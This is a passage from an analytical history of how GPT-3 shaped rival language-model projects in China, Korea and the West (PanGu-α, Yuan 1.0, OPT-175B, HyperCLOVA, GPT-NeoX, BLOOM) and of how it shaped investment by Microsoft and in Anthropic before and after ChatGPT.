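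PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3 but much less thoroughly trained. According to Ding and Xiao, Huawei stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, or about one for every five parameters. The loss was still falling, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that the model was under-trained. Its final loss of 2.49 was only 3.5% below the 2.58 of their 13-billion-parameter version. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues predicts a reduction of almost 20% for that increase in size, given enough training text. Few-shot performance had made GPT-3 famous, but Zeng and colleagues reported few-shot tests only for their two smaller models.

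Alibaba's M6 series began in March 2021 with a sparse model of 100 billion parameters that handled both text and images. It reached a trillion parameters in May and 10 trillion in October. Alibaba's stated aim for the October model was to train extremely large models quickly with modest resources. M6's focus on multimodal models and efficient training owed more to Google's programme than to GPT-3. PLUG, Alibaba's dense language model, resembled GPT-3 more closely.

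Inspur, a server manufacturer, came closest to repeating OpenAI's experiment. Wu and colleagues at Inspur cited Kaplan and colleagues' finding that performance improves steadily with scale, and called GPT-3 a milestone because it could do new tasks without fine-tuning. They trained Yuan 1.0 on 180 billion tokens with 2,128 GPUs and compared its training compute with GPT-3's. They reported 4,095 petaflop-days, slightly more than GPT-3 took. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3,070, slightly less than GPT-3 took. Inspur's figure is probably higher because it includes recalculating intermediate results that were discarded to save memory.

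Wu and colleagues also said they had not built a sparse model, which would have needed less computation, because they knew of no mixture-of-experts model used for few-shot learning, while GPT-3 and PanGu-α had both done well at it. They trained their two smaller test models, with 13 billion parameters each, on 300 billion tokens, the same amount OpenAI used for every version of GPT-3.

Baidu began developing its ERNIE language models before GPT-3. The early versions had 12 or 24 layers, which at the usual widths means a few hundred million parameters at most. In July 2021 the company introduced ERNIE 3.0, which had 10 billion. The paper, *ERNIE 3.0* (2021), cites T5 and GPT-3 as proof that scaling up improves a model. Five months later Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, introduced a version with 260 billion parameters. They kept features that GPT-3 lacked, including training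 on a knowledge graph, a large database of facts and the relations between them. Like the Inspur team, they preferred a dense model because, as far as they knew, no sparse one had yet performed better.

Titan's training compute is hard to establish. Ding and Xiao's table implies that it was about 13% of GPT-3's, but in their text they cite an estimate of 3,634 petaflop-days, which is almost exactly GPT-3's total.

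Sun and colleagues justified the larger model by opening their paper with credit to GPT-3 for showing that larger models perform better, rather than citing the power laws their Baidu colleagues had published in 2017. This is evidence that GPT-3 impressed the engineers, but it doesn't show what persuaded Baidu's managers.

### A research line among others

Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that after GPT-3, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large language models to their research without suspending other projects. In her account, the big change came only with ChatGPT, which showed that such models could make money. Her account may seem hard to reconcile with the number of models in Ding and Xiao's survey and the size of the largest.

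How the companies used their chips supports Hao's view, however. Halfway through training its 207-billion-parameter model, Huawei took away half of the 2,048 processors to run other experiments. Alibaba had planned to train PLUG on 128 chips for 120 days but cut the time to 35 days. PLUG and the two largest M6 models together used about 15% of GPT-3's compute. Companies that had staked their future on language models would hardly have treated their biggest training runs this way. They were willing to fund very large models that they could announce, but much less willing to pay for all the training those models needed.

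Inspur is an exception, and Baidu may be another. Hao doesn't include Inspur in her list, and Inspur sells servers, which gives it a special reason to demonstrate an enormous training run. If Titan matched GPT-3's compute, Baidu spent more on language models than Hao's description suggests, though that run could still have been one project among many.

Events after ChatGPT also support her view. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* reports that in August 2023 the government approved the first eight chatbots and similar models for public release. The number later rose to 117. These approvals count public services, so they cannot be compared directly with the 26 research models in the survey. Regulation had also held some of the services back, but many new companies had still entered the field.

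GPT-3 therefore had a real but limited influence on the companies. It probably explains why they built dense models with more than 200 billion parameters in 2021, since none had built anything similar before and their engineers cited GPT-3 as their reason. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have received a billion dollars for such a technology without a clear picture of what it would look like and what it would be good for. GPT-3 supplied part of that picture. Testimony from the executives and officials who paid for the models is missing. The state-sponsored Peng Cheng Lab, for example, took part in both PanGu-α and Titan, and its reasons may have had as much to do with Chinese chips as with OpenAI.

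### A model that China could not use

OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-3 gave Chinese laboratories a separate reason to build their own models. OpenAI did not offer its API in China, and Ding and Xiao found that this caused anxiety about being shut out. In a BAAI video, one of the institute's experts warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models turned into a strategic resource. He compared developing large models to an arms race and said BAAI had a duty to release its own.

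OpenAI had withheld GPT-3 partly to prevent misuse, but this left well-funded Chinese laboratories knowing that such a model was possible and unable to buy access to it. The CPM and PanGu-α teams both cited the lack of access as a reason for their work. Open access would not have removed the motive entirely, since GPT-3 would still have been an American model trained mostly on English. It might have made the work less urgent, but it would also have let Chinese engineers study GPT-3 more closely.

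### From Tang's group to Zhipu

Tang's group at Tsinghua also founded a company, Zhipu, to develop uses for Wu Dao. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, Zhipu, Tsinghua and BAAI released a model with 130 billion parameters that worked in Chinese and English. *GLM-130B* (2022) describes it as open, and researchers could apply to download it and run it on a single server. The developers had returned to the scale of GPT-3 but kept the GLM name and training method from the first year of Wu Dao.

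Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, later attracted considerable investment from Chinese companies and venture capital funds, according to Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* lists its GLM-5.3 as using 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters on each token. Most of the other large Chinese models on the list are also sparse, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. BAAI's figure of 1.75 trillion would no longer stand out. Developers now commonly publish the number of parameters used per token alongside the total, which makes comparison with a dense model much fairer.

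DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, is harder to connect with GPT-3. It began in 2023, after both GPT-3 and ChatGPT had come out, so dates alone cannot separate their influence. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that most American commentators did not foresee DeepSeek's success, and that Alibaba had been developing its Qwen models since long before. It also calls Chinese models with openly released parameters "unavoidable" in today's global competition.

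## Copies and open versions: OPT-175B, HyperCLOVA, GPT-NeoX and BLOOM

Two of the teams that followed OpenAI said openly that they wanted to reproduce GPT-3, although large companies rarely explain in public why they approved an expensive model. Ben Cottier knew of no other explicit attempts when he wrote *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* for Rethink Priorities. One of the teams, at Facebook's parent company Meta, published OPT-175B in May 2022. The other, the volunteer group EleutherAI, got as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. The developers of four other models of the period followed GPT-3's general design for their own purposes.

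| Model | Developer | Announced or published | Parameters | Main purpose | Who provided the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | NAVER | May 2021 | 204 billion | A Korean model for its own services | NAVER |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | Selling access | AI21 Labs |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | Research and a showcase for their software | Microsoft and Nvidia |
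| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | April 2022 | 20 billion | An open model for researchers | CoreWeave, free of charge |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Replicating GPT-3 for researchers | Meta |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | An open multilingual model | French research agencies |

### Meta's replica

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote that they aimed to replicate "the performance and sizes of the GPT-3 class of models". They objected that outsiders could use such models only through paid APIs, if at all, and so could not study why the models worked or where their biases came from. Meta AI gave the public the same reason in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). Meta did not sell access to language models, so it lost little by sharing one. But the researchers' choices fit their stated aim, and they even left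 out measures to reduce offensive output because they wanted a faithful copy.

The team took most of its settings from the GPT-3 paper, partly to lower the risk of training problems. It used the same number of layers and planned its training schedule around 300 billion tokens, although it had collected only about 180 billion. DeepMind published its Chinchilla results after Meta had finished training, so Meta repeated OpenAI's mistake of using too little text for a model that large. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that more data might still improve the model.

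Karen Hao writes that the researchers assembled the computing power without backing from Meta's leaders. But in the OPT paper's acknowledgements, the researchers thank Joelle Pineau and Antoine Bordes, who ran Meta's AI research laboratory, for supporting the project internally. Hao may have meant the executives above Pineau and Bordes. If so, GPT-3 had convinced researchers and their immediate managers at Meta well before it convinced the people in charge of the company's budget.

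Cottier puts the whole project at 78 days, including 33 days of training. But the training run spanned about two months, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to *OPT-175B*, an online technical note. By the note's calculation, which divides the total number of operations by the speed of the chips, the chips were doing useful work only 52% to 59% of the time.

Hardware failures took up much of the rest. Meta used 992 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation after the V100s that OpenAI had used. In two months the engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. They estimated that the system had restarted itself another 70 times or more. Sometimes the loss shot up instead of falling. The engineers then went back to an earlier saved version of the model, lowered the learning rate and tried again. At one point they switched to a simpler training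 algorithm, found that progress soon stalled, and switched back.

Meta published its software and the 114-page logbook in which the engineers on duty had recorded all this. Developers usually leave such troubles out of their papers, and a team planning its first run of this size could learn from the logbook how many spare machines and how much night work to expect. Meta gave the 175-billion-parameter model only to researchers who applied for it, under a non-commercial licence, but let anyone download the smaller versions.

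It is doubtful that OPT-175B equalled GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 16 language tests, using OpenAI's prompts. Without examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tests and did worse on three, while results on the other three varied erratically with model size. With examples in the prompt, OPT-175B's average was somewhat lower. It also produced more toxic text than the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling, probably because its training data included a lot of unmoderated discussion from Reddit. When given an instruction, it tended to write a conversation that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. Zhang and colleagues thought the technology was not ready for commercial use.

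Cottier at first counted OPT-175B as a successful replication, which put the delay at 23 months from the GPT-3 paper. Readers objected that it was noticeably worse than GPT-3 at useful tasks, and he replied that he would probably no longer count it as one. By that stricter standard, replicating GPT-3 took longer than 23 months.

Meta built OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3, so GPT-3 clearly influenced it. It is less clear that GPT-3 made Meta build a large model sooner than it otherwise would have. Meta began training OPT-175B more than 17 months after the GPT-3 paper, when several other companies had already announced models of that size. Meta itself had already built sparse models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters and dense ones with up to 13 billion. By then its researchers may have been responding to closed models in general, of which GPT-3 was the best known.

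### A Korean GPT-3

NAVER, South Korea's largest internet company, had announced HyperCLOVA much earlier, on 25 May 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper. It said the model had more parameters than GPT-3 and had learned from 6,500 times as much Korean text. Seok-Keun Jeong, who ran the division responsible, said that foreign technology companies were investing ever more in very large models and that NAVER wanted "technological independence" from them. The company called this "AI sovereignty". Chinese laboratories had given similar reasons, but NAVER also had an immediate commercial use for the model. Almost three weeks before the announcement, it had begun using HyperCLOVA to correct typing errors and suggest keywords in its search engine.

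NAVER's engineers were more direct about copying GPT-3. In *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) described "a Korean variant of 82B GPT-3", less than half the size of the model NAVER had announced in May. They wanted to fill two gaps OpenAI had left. Korean made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text, and OpenAI had published little about models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Models of that size might be cheaper to run and good enough for many products.

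Korean also needed a different way of dividing text into tokens. GPT-3's method starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and a single Korean character takes up three. Korean words carry much of their grammar in endings attached to a noun or verb. Kim and colleagues therefore used a program to separate stems from endings before forming tokens, and found this improved the model's performance.

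Few-shot learning worked in Korean much as it had in English. On a reading-comprehension test, the smallest HyperCLOVA model, with 137 million parameters, gave exactly the right answer 9% of the time, while the 82-billion-parameter model did so 69% of the time. A fine-tuned BERT model did better, at 74%. NAVER also built a tool, much like the one OpenAI offered its customers, that let staff with no machine-learning training try out prompts.

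The dates leave some doubt about whether GPT-3 prompted the project. An article on Futurium, a European Commission website, dates NAVER's heavy investment in large language models to autumn 2020, a few months after GPT-3 appeared, which fits that explanation. However, NAVER started operating its Nvidia supercomputer in October 2020 and must have ordered it earlier. If it placed the order before the GPT-3 paper came out, GPT-3 influenced how NAVER used the chips but not its decision to buy them.

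### AI21 Labs, Microsoft and Nvidia

AI21 Labs followed OpenAI in both its model and its business. Jurassic-1 was slightly larger than GPT-3, and AI21 sold access to it through an API. AI21 almost certainly knew that OpenAI had found customers for such a model, but its choice of size and product is only indirect evidence of what persuaded its investors.

Megatron-Turing NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was less influenced by it. Its name combines those of two earlier series of models. Nvidia had built the 8-billion-parameter Megatron in 2019, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG was the largest dense model until GPT-3 appeared. Both companies were already training larger and larger language models and had a commercial reason to continue, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft rents them out. GPT-3 may have encouraged them to jump from 17 billion parameters to 530 billion. Microsoft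 was also OpenAI's main investor, so its managers could have learned about GPT-3 before the paper came out.

### Models on donated chips

EleutherAI had no money for chips. It first used TPUs that Google lent to researchers for free, but these were not enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a young cloud-computing company, then provided Nvidia chips. According to Sid Black, one of the project's leaders, EleutherAI paid nothing for them. CoreWeave wanted to test its hardware and find out what customers would need to train language models.

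Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 A100 chips for 1,830 hours, or about 76 days. Searching for the best training settings at that size was impractical, so they relied on the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had listed learning rates for models of 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and EleutherAI picked a value in between. It also used the same batch size as OpenAI. It trained its model on more than 470 billion tokens, which was more text than OpenAI or Meta used for their larger models.

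EleutherAI let anyone download the finished model. Black and colleagues argued that researchers in AI safety needed open models because many interesting abilities appear only in large ones. They rejected the argument that secrecy prevents misuse, because they thought the governments and companies that could afford to train such models were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with them.

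Two French public agencies, CNRS and GENCI, gave the international research workshop BigScience computing time worth €3 million on the Jean Zay supercomputer to train BLOOM. With 176 billion parameters, BLOOM was almost exactly GPT-3's size, but BigScience wanted a multilingual model with open data and development, not a replica of GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that BLOOM, run on rented chips, could produce 150 million English words in a day for about $240, while the same amount of text from OpenAI's API would have cost $4,000.

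### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion

There are two explanations for why EleutherAI never built a model as large as GPT-3. One is that it lacked the chips, and the other is that its members held back because a larger open model might speed up the field.

The figures in EleutherAI's paper support the first explanation. Each chip did about 117 trillion operations a second, so all 96 together would have needed almost eleven months, even without interruptions, to do as much arithmetic as OpenAI did for GPT-3. EleutherAI would have had to persuade CoreWeave to lend far more chips or lend the same ones for most of a year.

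There is also some evidence of restraint. Black and colleagues took the danger of speeding up AI research seriously and wrote that their case for releasing the model depended on the circumstances. They thought the risk acceptable partly because the most ambitious developers already had better models and would learn little from this one. But that argument would also have applied to an open model the size of GPT-3, since DeepMind, Google and Microsoft all had larger ones by April 2022. The shortage of chips is the better-supported explanation, because it would have stopped EleutherAI whatever its members thought about the risks. Those worries may have made them less eager to look for more chips.

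### What slowed the copies

Cottier ranks the cost of computing power as the main obstacle to copying GPT-3 and engineering skill as the second. He gives these estimates, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including trials and failures | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
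| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the difference in cost comes from better chips, since an A100 could be up to six times as efficient as a V100. This gave would-be copiers a reason to wait. It also complicates any claim about GPT-3's influence, because a model built in 2022 may have depended as much on cheaper computing as on OpenAI's example.

Rethink Priorities estimates that a typical project of this kind spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81. Collecting the text cost less than salaries. The estimate leaves out the cost of hiring people with rare experience, so engineers may still have been hard to find. Skill and computing power could partly substitute for each other. Cottier thinks only the top three to seven laboratories had the engineers and equipment to replicate GPT-3 on a total computing budget of about $2 million. With $10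 million, a team could afford failed runs, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them might be enough.

A programming oversight gave each layer of EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B two separate versions of a component where the designers had intended a single shared one. By the time the team noticed, training was too far along to restart, so the error stayed in the model. Later tests on small models suggested that it had done no harm.

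### Megatron-LM and the diffusion cascade

Nvidia had removed part of the engineering obstacle before GPT-3 appeared. In September 2019 it published Megatron-LM, the software behind its Megatron model, which was based closely on GPT-2. Megatron-LM lets many chips share a model that is too large for any one of them. It splits the large tables of parameters in each layer among the chips. Each chip does its part of the multiplication, and the chips combine their results before moving on to the next layer.

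The chips have to exchange results constantly, so this works best when they are in the same machine. EleutherAI split each layer between two chips and divided the layers into four groups, so the eight chips in each server held a complete copy of the model. The twelve servers trained their copies on different text and regularly combined the updates, which required less traffic between machines. Black found Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft, frustrating to work with, but he was glad to have them.

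The developers of all six models in the first table used Nvidia's Megatron-LM, including Meta, which had plenty of engineers. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 told Toby Shevlane that with this software and enough money, a high school student could do the same. Nvidia later extended the software to larger models and published its methods, filling some of the gap that OpenAI had left by keeping its tools private. Nvidia's public code included a script for training a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and Meta took some of its initial settings from that script. Nvidia had good reason to share its work, since every new developer of large models was a potential customer for its chips.

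Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade. A developer may keep its model private, but as others try to match it, they publish software, datasets, smaller models and accounts of their methods. Each publication removes an obstacle for the next team, so the model becomes easier to reproduce even if the original developer releases nothing more. For example, EleutherAI assembled the Pile, a collection of text, in 2020 to train its own models, but AI21 used it for Jurassic-1 and Meta used parts of it for OPT-175B. Meta then published its own software and logbook. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed how to match GPT-3 with roughly a third of the compute.

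If Cottier is right, a company that wants to slow others down has to keep its tools and methods private as well as its model, and other companies have to do the same. The cascade mattered most to groups such as EleutherAI, which could get chips from a sponsor but could not have written everything themselves.

Developers with good tools still needed a reason to spend millions of dollars using them. Megatron-LM had been public for eight months when GPT-3 appeared, but nobody had announced another dense model even a fifth of GPT-3's size. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities above donated compute and open software as a cause of the later models. Black and colleagues likewise wrote that the most important thing driving such research was "the knowledge that scaling LLMs was possible in the first place". They considered the details of any particular model easy to replace, because so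 many developers had managed to build one.

EleutherAI had an interest in saying so, because this view makes its own releases look harmless and OpenAI's paper look decisive. The view also does not independently support Connor Leahy's complaint that OpenAI had destroyed a useful prejudice against scaling, since Leahy co-wrote the GPT-NeoX paper, which cites his earlier writing on this point. The order of events is better evidence, because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of OpenAI. The software came out in 2019, but the rush to use it for models of more than 100 billion parameters came only after GPT-3.

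## Investors: what GPT-3 changed in funding

Microsoft made its first large investment in OpenAI before GPT-3 existed. It agreed to put in $1 billion in July 2019, ten months before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, so the paper cannot have caused that decision. The deal did help to make GPT-3 possible. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer within six months, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. (If they needed most of those six months, OpenAI finished training GPT-3 later than October 2019, the date Ben Cottier guesses.)

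### Why Microsoft invested in 2019

Two years earlier, Microsoft had turned down OpenAI's request for 10,000 servers to train a program that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive called the cost "a non-starter", according to GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI took the project to Google. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was still complaining that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

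In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates, Scott (2019) wrote that he had dismissed OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to win games. He took them more seriously once they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft already had the design of Google's BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, but needed about six months to train its own version. Meanwhile, Google was putting such models into its products, and one measure of how well its search engine answered questions had risen by 10 percentage points. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

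Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and told her it explained why he wanted the deal. Scott and Hood asked the board for the $1 billion that month, in a memo that again cited Google's lead. The public copy omits much of the four-page email, so Scott may have had other reasons too. But the public part shows that a Google language model helped persuade Microsoft to pay for the computer that trained GPT-3.

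Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that Bill Gates was the last holdout among Microsoft's leaders over a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI's Dota program and its robotic hand that solved a Rubik's Cube had not excited him. He wanted a model that could digest books, grasp scientific concepts and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a small group of OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which had a limited ability to summarize text and answer questions. In Hao's account, the demonstration won Gates over just enough for the deal to go through.

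David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI before his year at Google, told the Latent Space podcast about a similar occasion. He flew to Seattle with Sam Altman and OpenAI's finance chief for the last meeting before Microsoft invested, and brought a slightly larger version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had finished a day or two earlier. He had rehearsed some examples, but he knew he would have to let Nadella and Scott type in anything they liked, and the thought kept him up all night. Luan mentions Nadella, Scott and Hood, but not Gates, as his audience, so this may have been a different meeting.

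Nadella's testimony suggests that the demonstration changed Gates's mind less than Hao implies. He said in a deposition that Gates had been clear in "wanting us to just do our own", meaning that Microsoft should develop AI itself. Nadella said that he and Scott had driven the decision because they found OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives. He was speaking years later, when his company was a defendant and GPT-3 and ChatGPT had made that judgment look good. Scott's email is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, and it shows that he was still making the case to Gates two months after the April demonstration.

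Microsoft had reasons to invest in OpenAI whether or not it accepted the scaling hypothesis. Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it computing power through its Azure cloud service than from its share of OpenAI's profits. Scott wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build, as the demands of Google's researchers did for Google.

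### The exclusive licence of 2020

In September 2020, four months after the GPT-3 paper, Microsoft (2020) announced what it called an exclusive licence to the model. OpenAI (2020) described the licence more modestly, saying that Microsoft could use GPT-3 in its own products and services and that other customers would keep their access through the API. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) noted that this was an unusual kind of exclusivity. Presumably Microsoft could build the model itself into its software, while everyone else had to use the API.

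Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft announced a price for the GPT-3 licence, and Microsoft may not have paid for it separately. OpenAI described the licence as part of the companies' 2019 partnership, and GeekWire reports that Microsoft's first $1 billion had already bought it a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. The agreement shows that Microsoft now saw uses for a large language model in its own products, but it is poor evidence that GPT-3 had made Microsoft willing to spend more.

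The API gave both companies some evidence of demand. Three months after opening it, OpenAI said it had received tens of thousands of applications for access.

### Microsoft's next two investments

In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to another $2 billion in OpenAI. Altman had told Microsoft's negotiators the month before that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". GPT-3 probably made the investment easier to approve, but the 2019 agreement had already included an option for a second billion, so GPT-3 accounts for at most part of the sum. Microsoft kept the investment private until January 2023, so it cannot have encouraged other investors to follow.

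The third investment was much larger, and Microsoft began preparing it before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In April 2022, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software of its early personal computers, and Microsoft went on to dominate the business. GeekWire reports that Nadella wrote this as Microsoft prepared to invest $10 billion more, though an earlier GeekWire article dates the start of negotiations to the summer of 2022.

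By then Microsoft was using OpenAI's models in Copilot, a tool that helps programmers write code. Fortune (2023) reports that a limited set of Azure customers had also been able to use OpenAI's technology since Microsoft unveiled the service in 2021. Nadella also testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself. Backing OpenAI therefore meant diverting scarce computing power from Microsoft's own AI teams.

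But Microsoft wanted to see revenue first. Mira Murati, then responsible for OpenAI's commercial applications and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. According to her, Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed OpenAI to reach that figure to justify investing as much as $10 billion.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal in January 2023, almost two months after ChatGPT's public release. Microsoft described it only as a "multibillion dollar investment", but later court testimony put it at $10 billion. ChatGPT's success may have settled remaining doubts or changed the terms, but it did not start the talks.

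These dates come from exhibits that Musk's lawyers chose to support his claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. The exhibits probably overrepresent messages about profit, but the lawyers had less reason to choose misleading investment dates.

Microsoft's later investments are good evidence that GPT-3 and the products built on it kept a large investor interested. They are weaker evidence for the demonstration effect, because Microsoft did not need the paper to learn how well GPT-3 worked. Publication helped mainly by attracting customers, whose interest Microsoft could then consider.

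### Backing the idea or its founders

Anthropic is a useful test of what start-up investors believed, because its founders had led the work on GPT-3. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020. The following May, a year after the GPT-3 paper, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million for "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems. That was more than twice Cottier's estimate of what OpenAI had spent on all the computing behind GPT-3. The announcement listed GPT-3 and scaling laws among the team's earlier work.

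Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million round. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* lists Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Schmidt later told Big Technology (2025) that an investor that early has "essentially no data" about revenue, the market or the product, and has to judge the people. He already knew Amodei socially and considered him a brilliant scientist, but had expected Anthropic to remain a small research laboratory.

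Schmidt's account suggests that he was backing Amodei more than the idea of scaling. But the two are hard to separate, because building GPT-3 was a large part of what made Amodei's team attractive. Amodei told investors that Anthropic had the people to build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost. That offer would appeal only to investors who already thought such models worth building, or who wanted people worried about AI's dangers to be among those building them. Several of Anthropic's early backers belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken those dangers seriously. Some of them might have funded the same people for research that needed far less computing power.

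In its next round, in 2022, Anthropic raised $580 million, almost five times as much as in its first, to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure." It had only about 40 employees at the time. The round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Big Technology puts FTX's contribution at a reported $500 million, for a 13.56% stake. If that figure is right, FTX supplied about 70% of the money Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. Amodei describes Bankman-Fried as optimistic about AI's progress and interested in safety, a combination that suited Anthropic but was unusual among investors.

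Luan's start-up, Adept, raised large sums from other investors on the same argument. Latent Space's hosts put its total funding at $420 million by early 2024, including $350 million from the latest round. One of the hosts, a venture investor, thought many of his peers preferred companies that added AI to an existing product over one that needed $400 million. So even after ChatGPT, some investors were willing to fund uses of large models but not the training of them.

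Cohere, AI21 Labs and Inflection also raised money from investors before ChatGPT's release, so Anthropic's investors do not represent the whole market. Other developers, such as EleutherAI and BigScience, relied on donated chips.

The reasons investors gave in public changed little after ChatGPT. When the venture capital firm Spark Capital invested in Anthropic in 2023, one of its partners praised the company's "world-class technical team", much as Schmidt later did when he recalled his own decision. The amounts invested are better evidence of whether ChatGPT changed investors' views than such statements, because an investor has every reason to compliment the founders in a press release.

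### The money after ChatGPT

| Period | Date | Who paid | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-3 | July 2019 | Microsoft | Investment in OpenAI | $1 billion |
| Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT | September 2020 | Microsoft | Licence for GPT-3 | No price announced |
| | March 2021 | Microsoft | Investment in OpenAI | Up to $2 billion |
| | May 2021 | Tallinn and others | Investment in Anthropic | $124 million |
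| | 2022 | Bankman-Fried and others | Investment in Anthropic | $580 million |
| After ChatGPT | January 2023 | Microsoft | Investment in OpenAI | $10 billion |
| | To mid-2025 | Amazon, Google and others | Investment in Anthropic | About $19 billion |
| | 2025 | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | Capital spending | About $410 billion |
| | 2026 (planned) | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | Capital spending | About $725 billion |

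By mid-2025 Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google. It had raised less than 4% of that before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft's commitment to OpenAI also grew. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified in May 2026 that the company's total spending related to OpenAI would reach "upwards of $100 billion" by the end of June. That total included the $13 billion Microsoft had promised to invest, but most of the money went on data centres and the cost of running OpenAI's systems.

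In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes this as the company's target. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero. The memo was written after ChatGPT's release, so it does not show what Microsoft expected in 2021 or even in April 2022.

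The figures for capital spending are larger still, but they cover a full year of buildings and equipment for everything the four companies do, including ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses. The companies also spent heavily on data centres before ChatGPT, so only the increase could be due to AI, and not all of that to language models. Tom's Hardware reported the $725 billion plan after the companies' first-quarter results in 2026, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans again. Even with a generous allowance for unrelated spending, this is far more than the investments in the table between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Those add up to $2.7 billion at most, which is less than two days of the four companies' planned spending for 2026.

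Hao concludes in *Empire of AI* that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not put "unqualified sums" into scaling until after ChatGPT. Nadella gave her conclusion some support when he testified, according to Quartz (2026), that other potential investors had declined to invest in OpenAI in its early days. However, he was defending Microsoft's role and had reason to stress the risk it had taken.

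Microsoft's plans of April 2022 show that at least one company was prepared to spend billions on language models before ChatGPT, so Hao is wrong if she means that nobody was. Her claim holds up better if "unqualified" means without firm conditions. Microsoft wanted $100 million in revenue before it committed the $10 billion, and it was an existing partner whose cloud business would profit from OpenAI's growth. Anthropic's $580 million came mostly from a single investor with an unusual interest in AI safety. GPT-3 helped to attract this money, but the two cases don't show that investors in general had decided to fund ever larger models.

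## How much earlier rivals moved, and whether ChatGPT mattered more

GPT-3 influenced nearly all of OpenAI's rivals in some way, but its importance depends largely on whether it led them to act weeks or years earlier than they otherwise would have. The funding figures suggest that ChatGPT, released two and a half years later, had a larger effect.

The table compares the main cases using Ben Cottier's category of GPT-3-like models. Rethink Priorities defines these as dense models trained to predict text with at least 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. Huawei's PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained with less than 10²³ FLOP, so it doesn't count.

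| Rival | Earlier work | First GPT-3-like model | Best testimony | Evidence that GPT-3 changed its plans | Response to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Language models for alignment research, from late 2019 | Gopher, trained by December 2020 | Irving, who worked on Gopher | Fairly strong for resources, weak for the start of the work | Merger with Google Brain |
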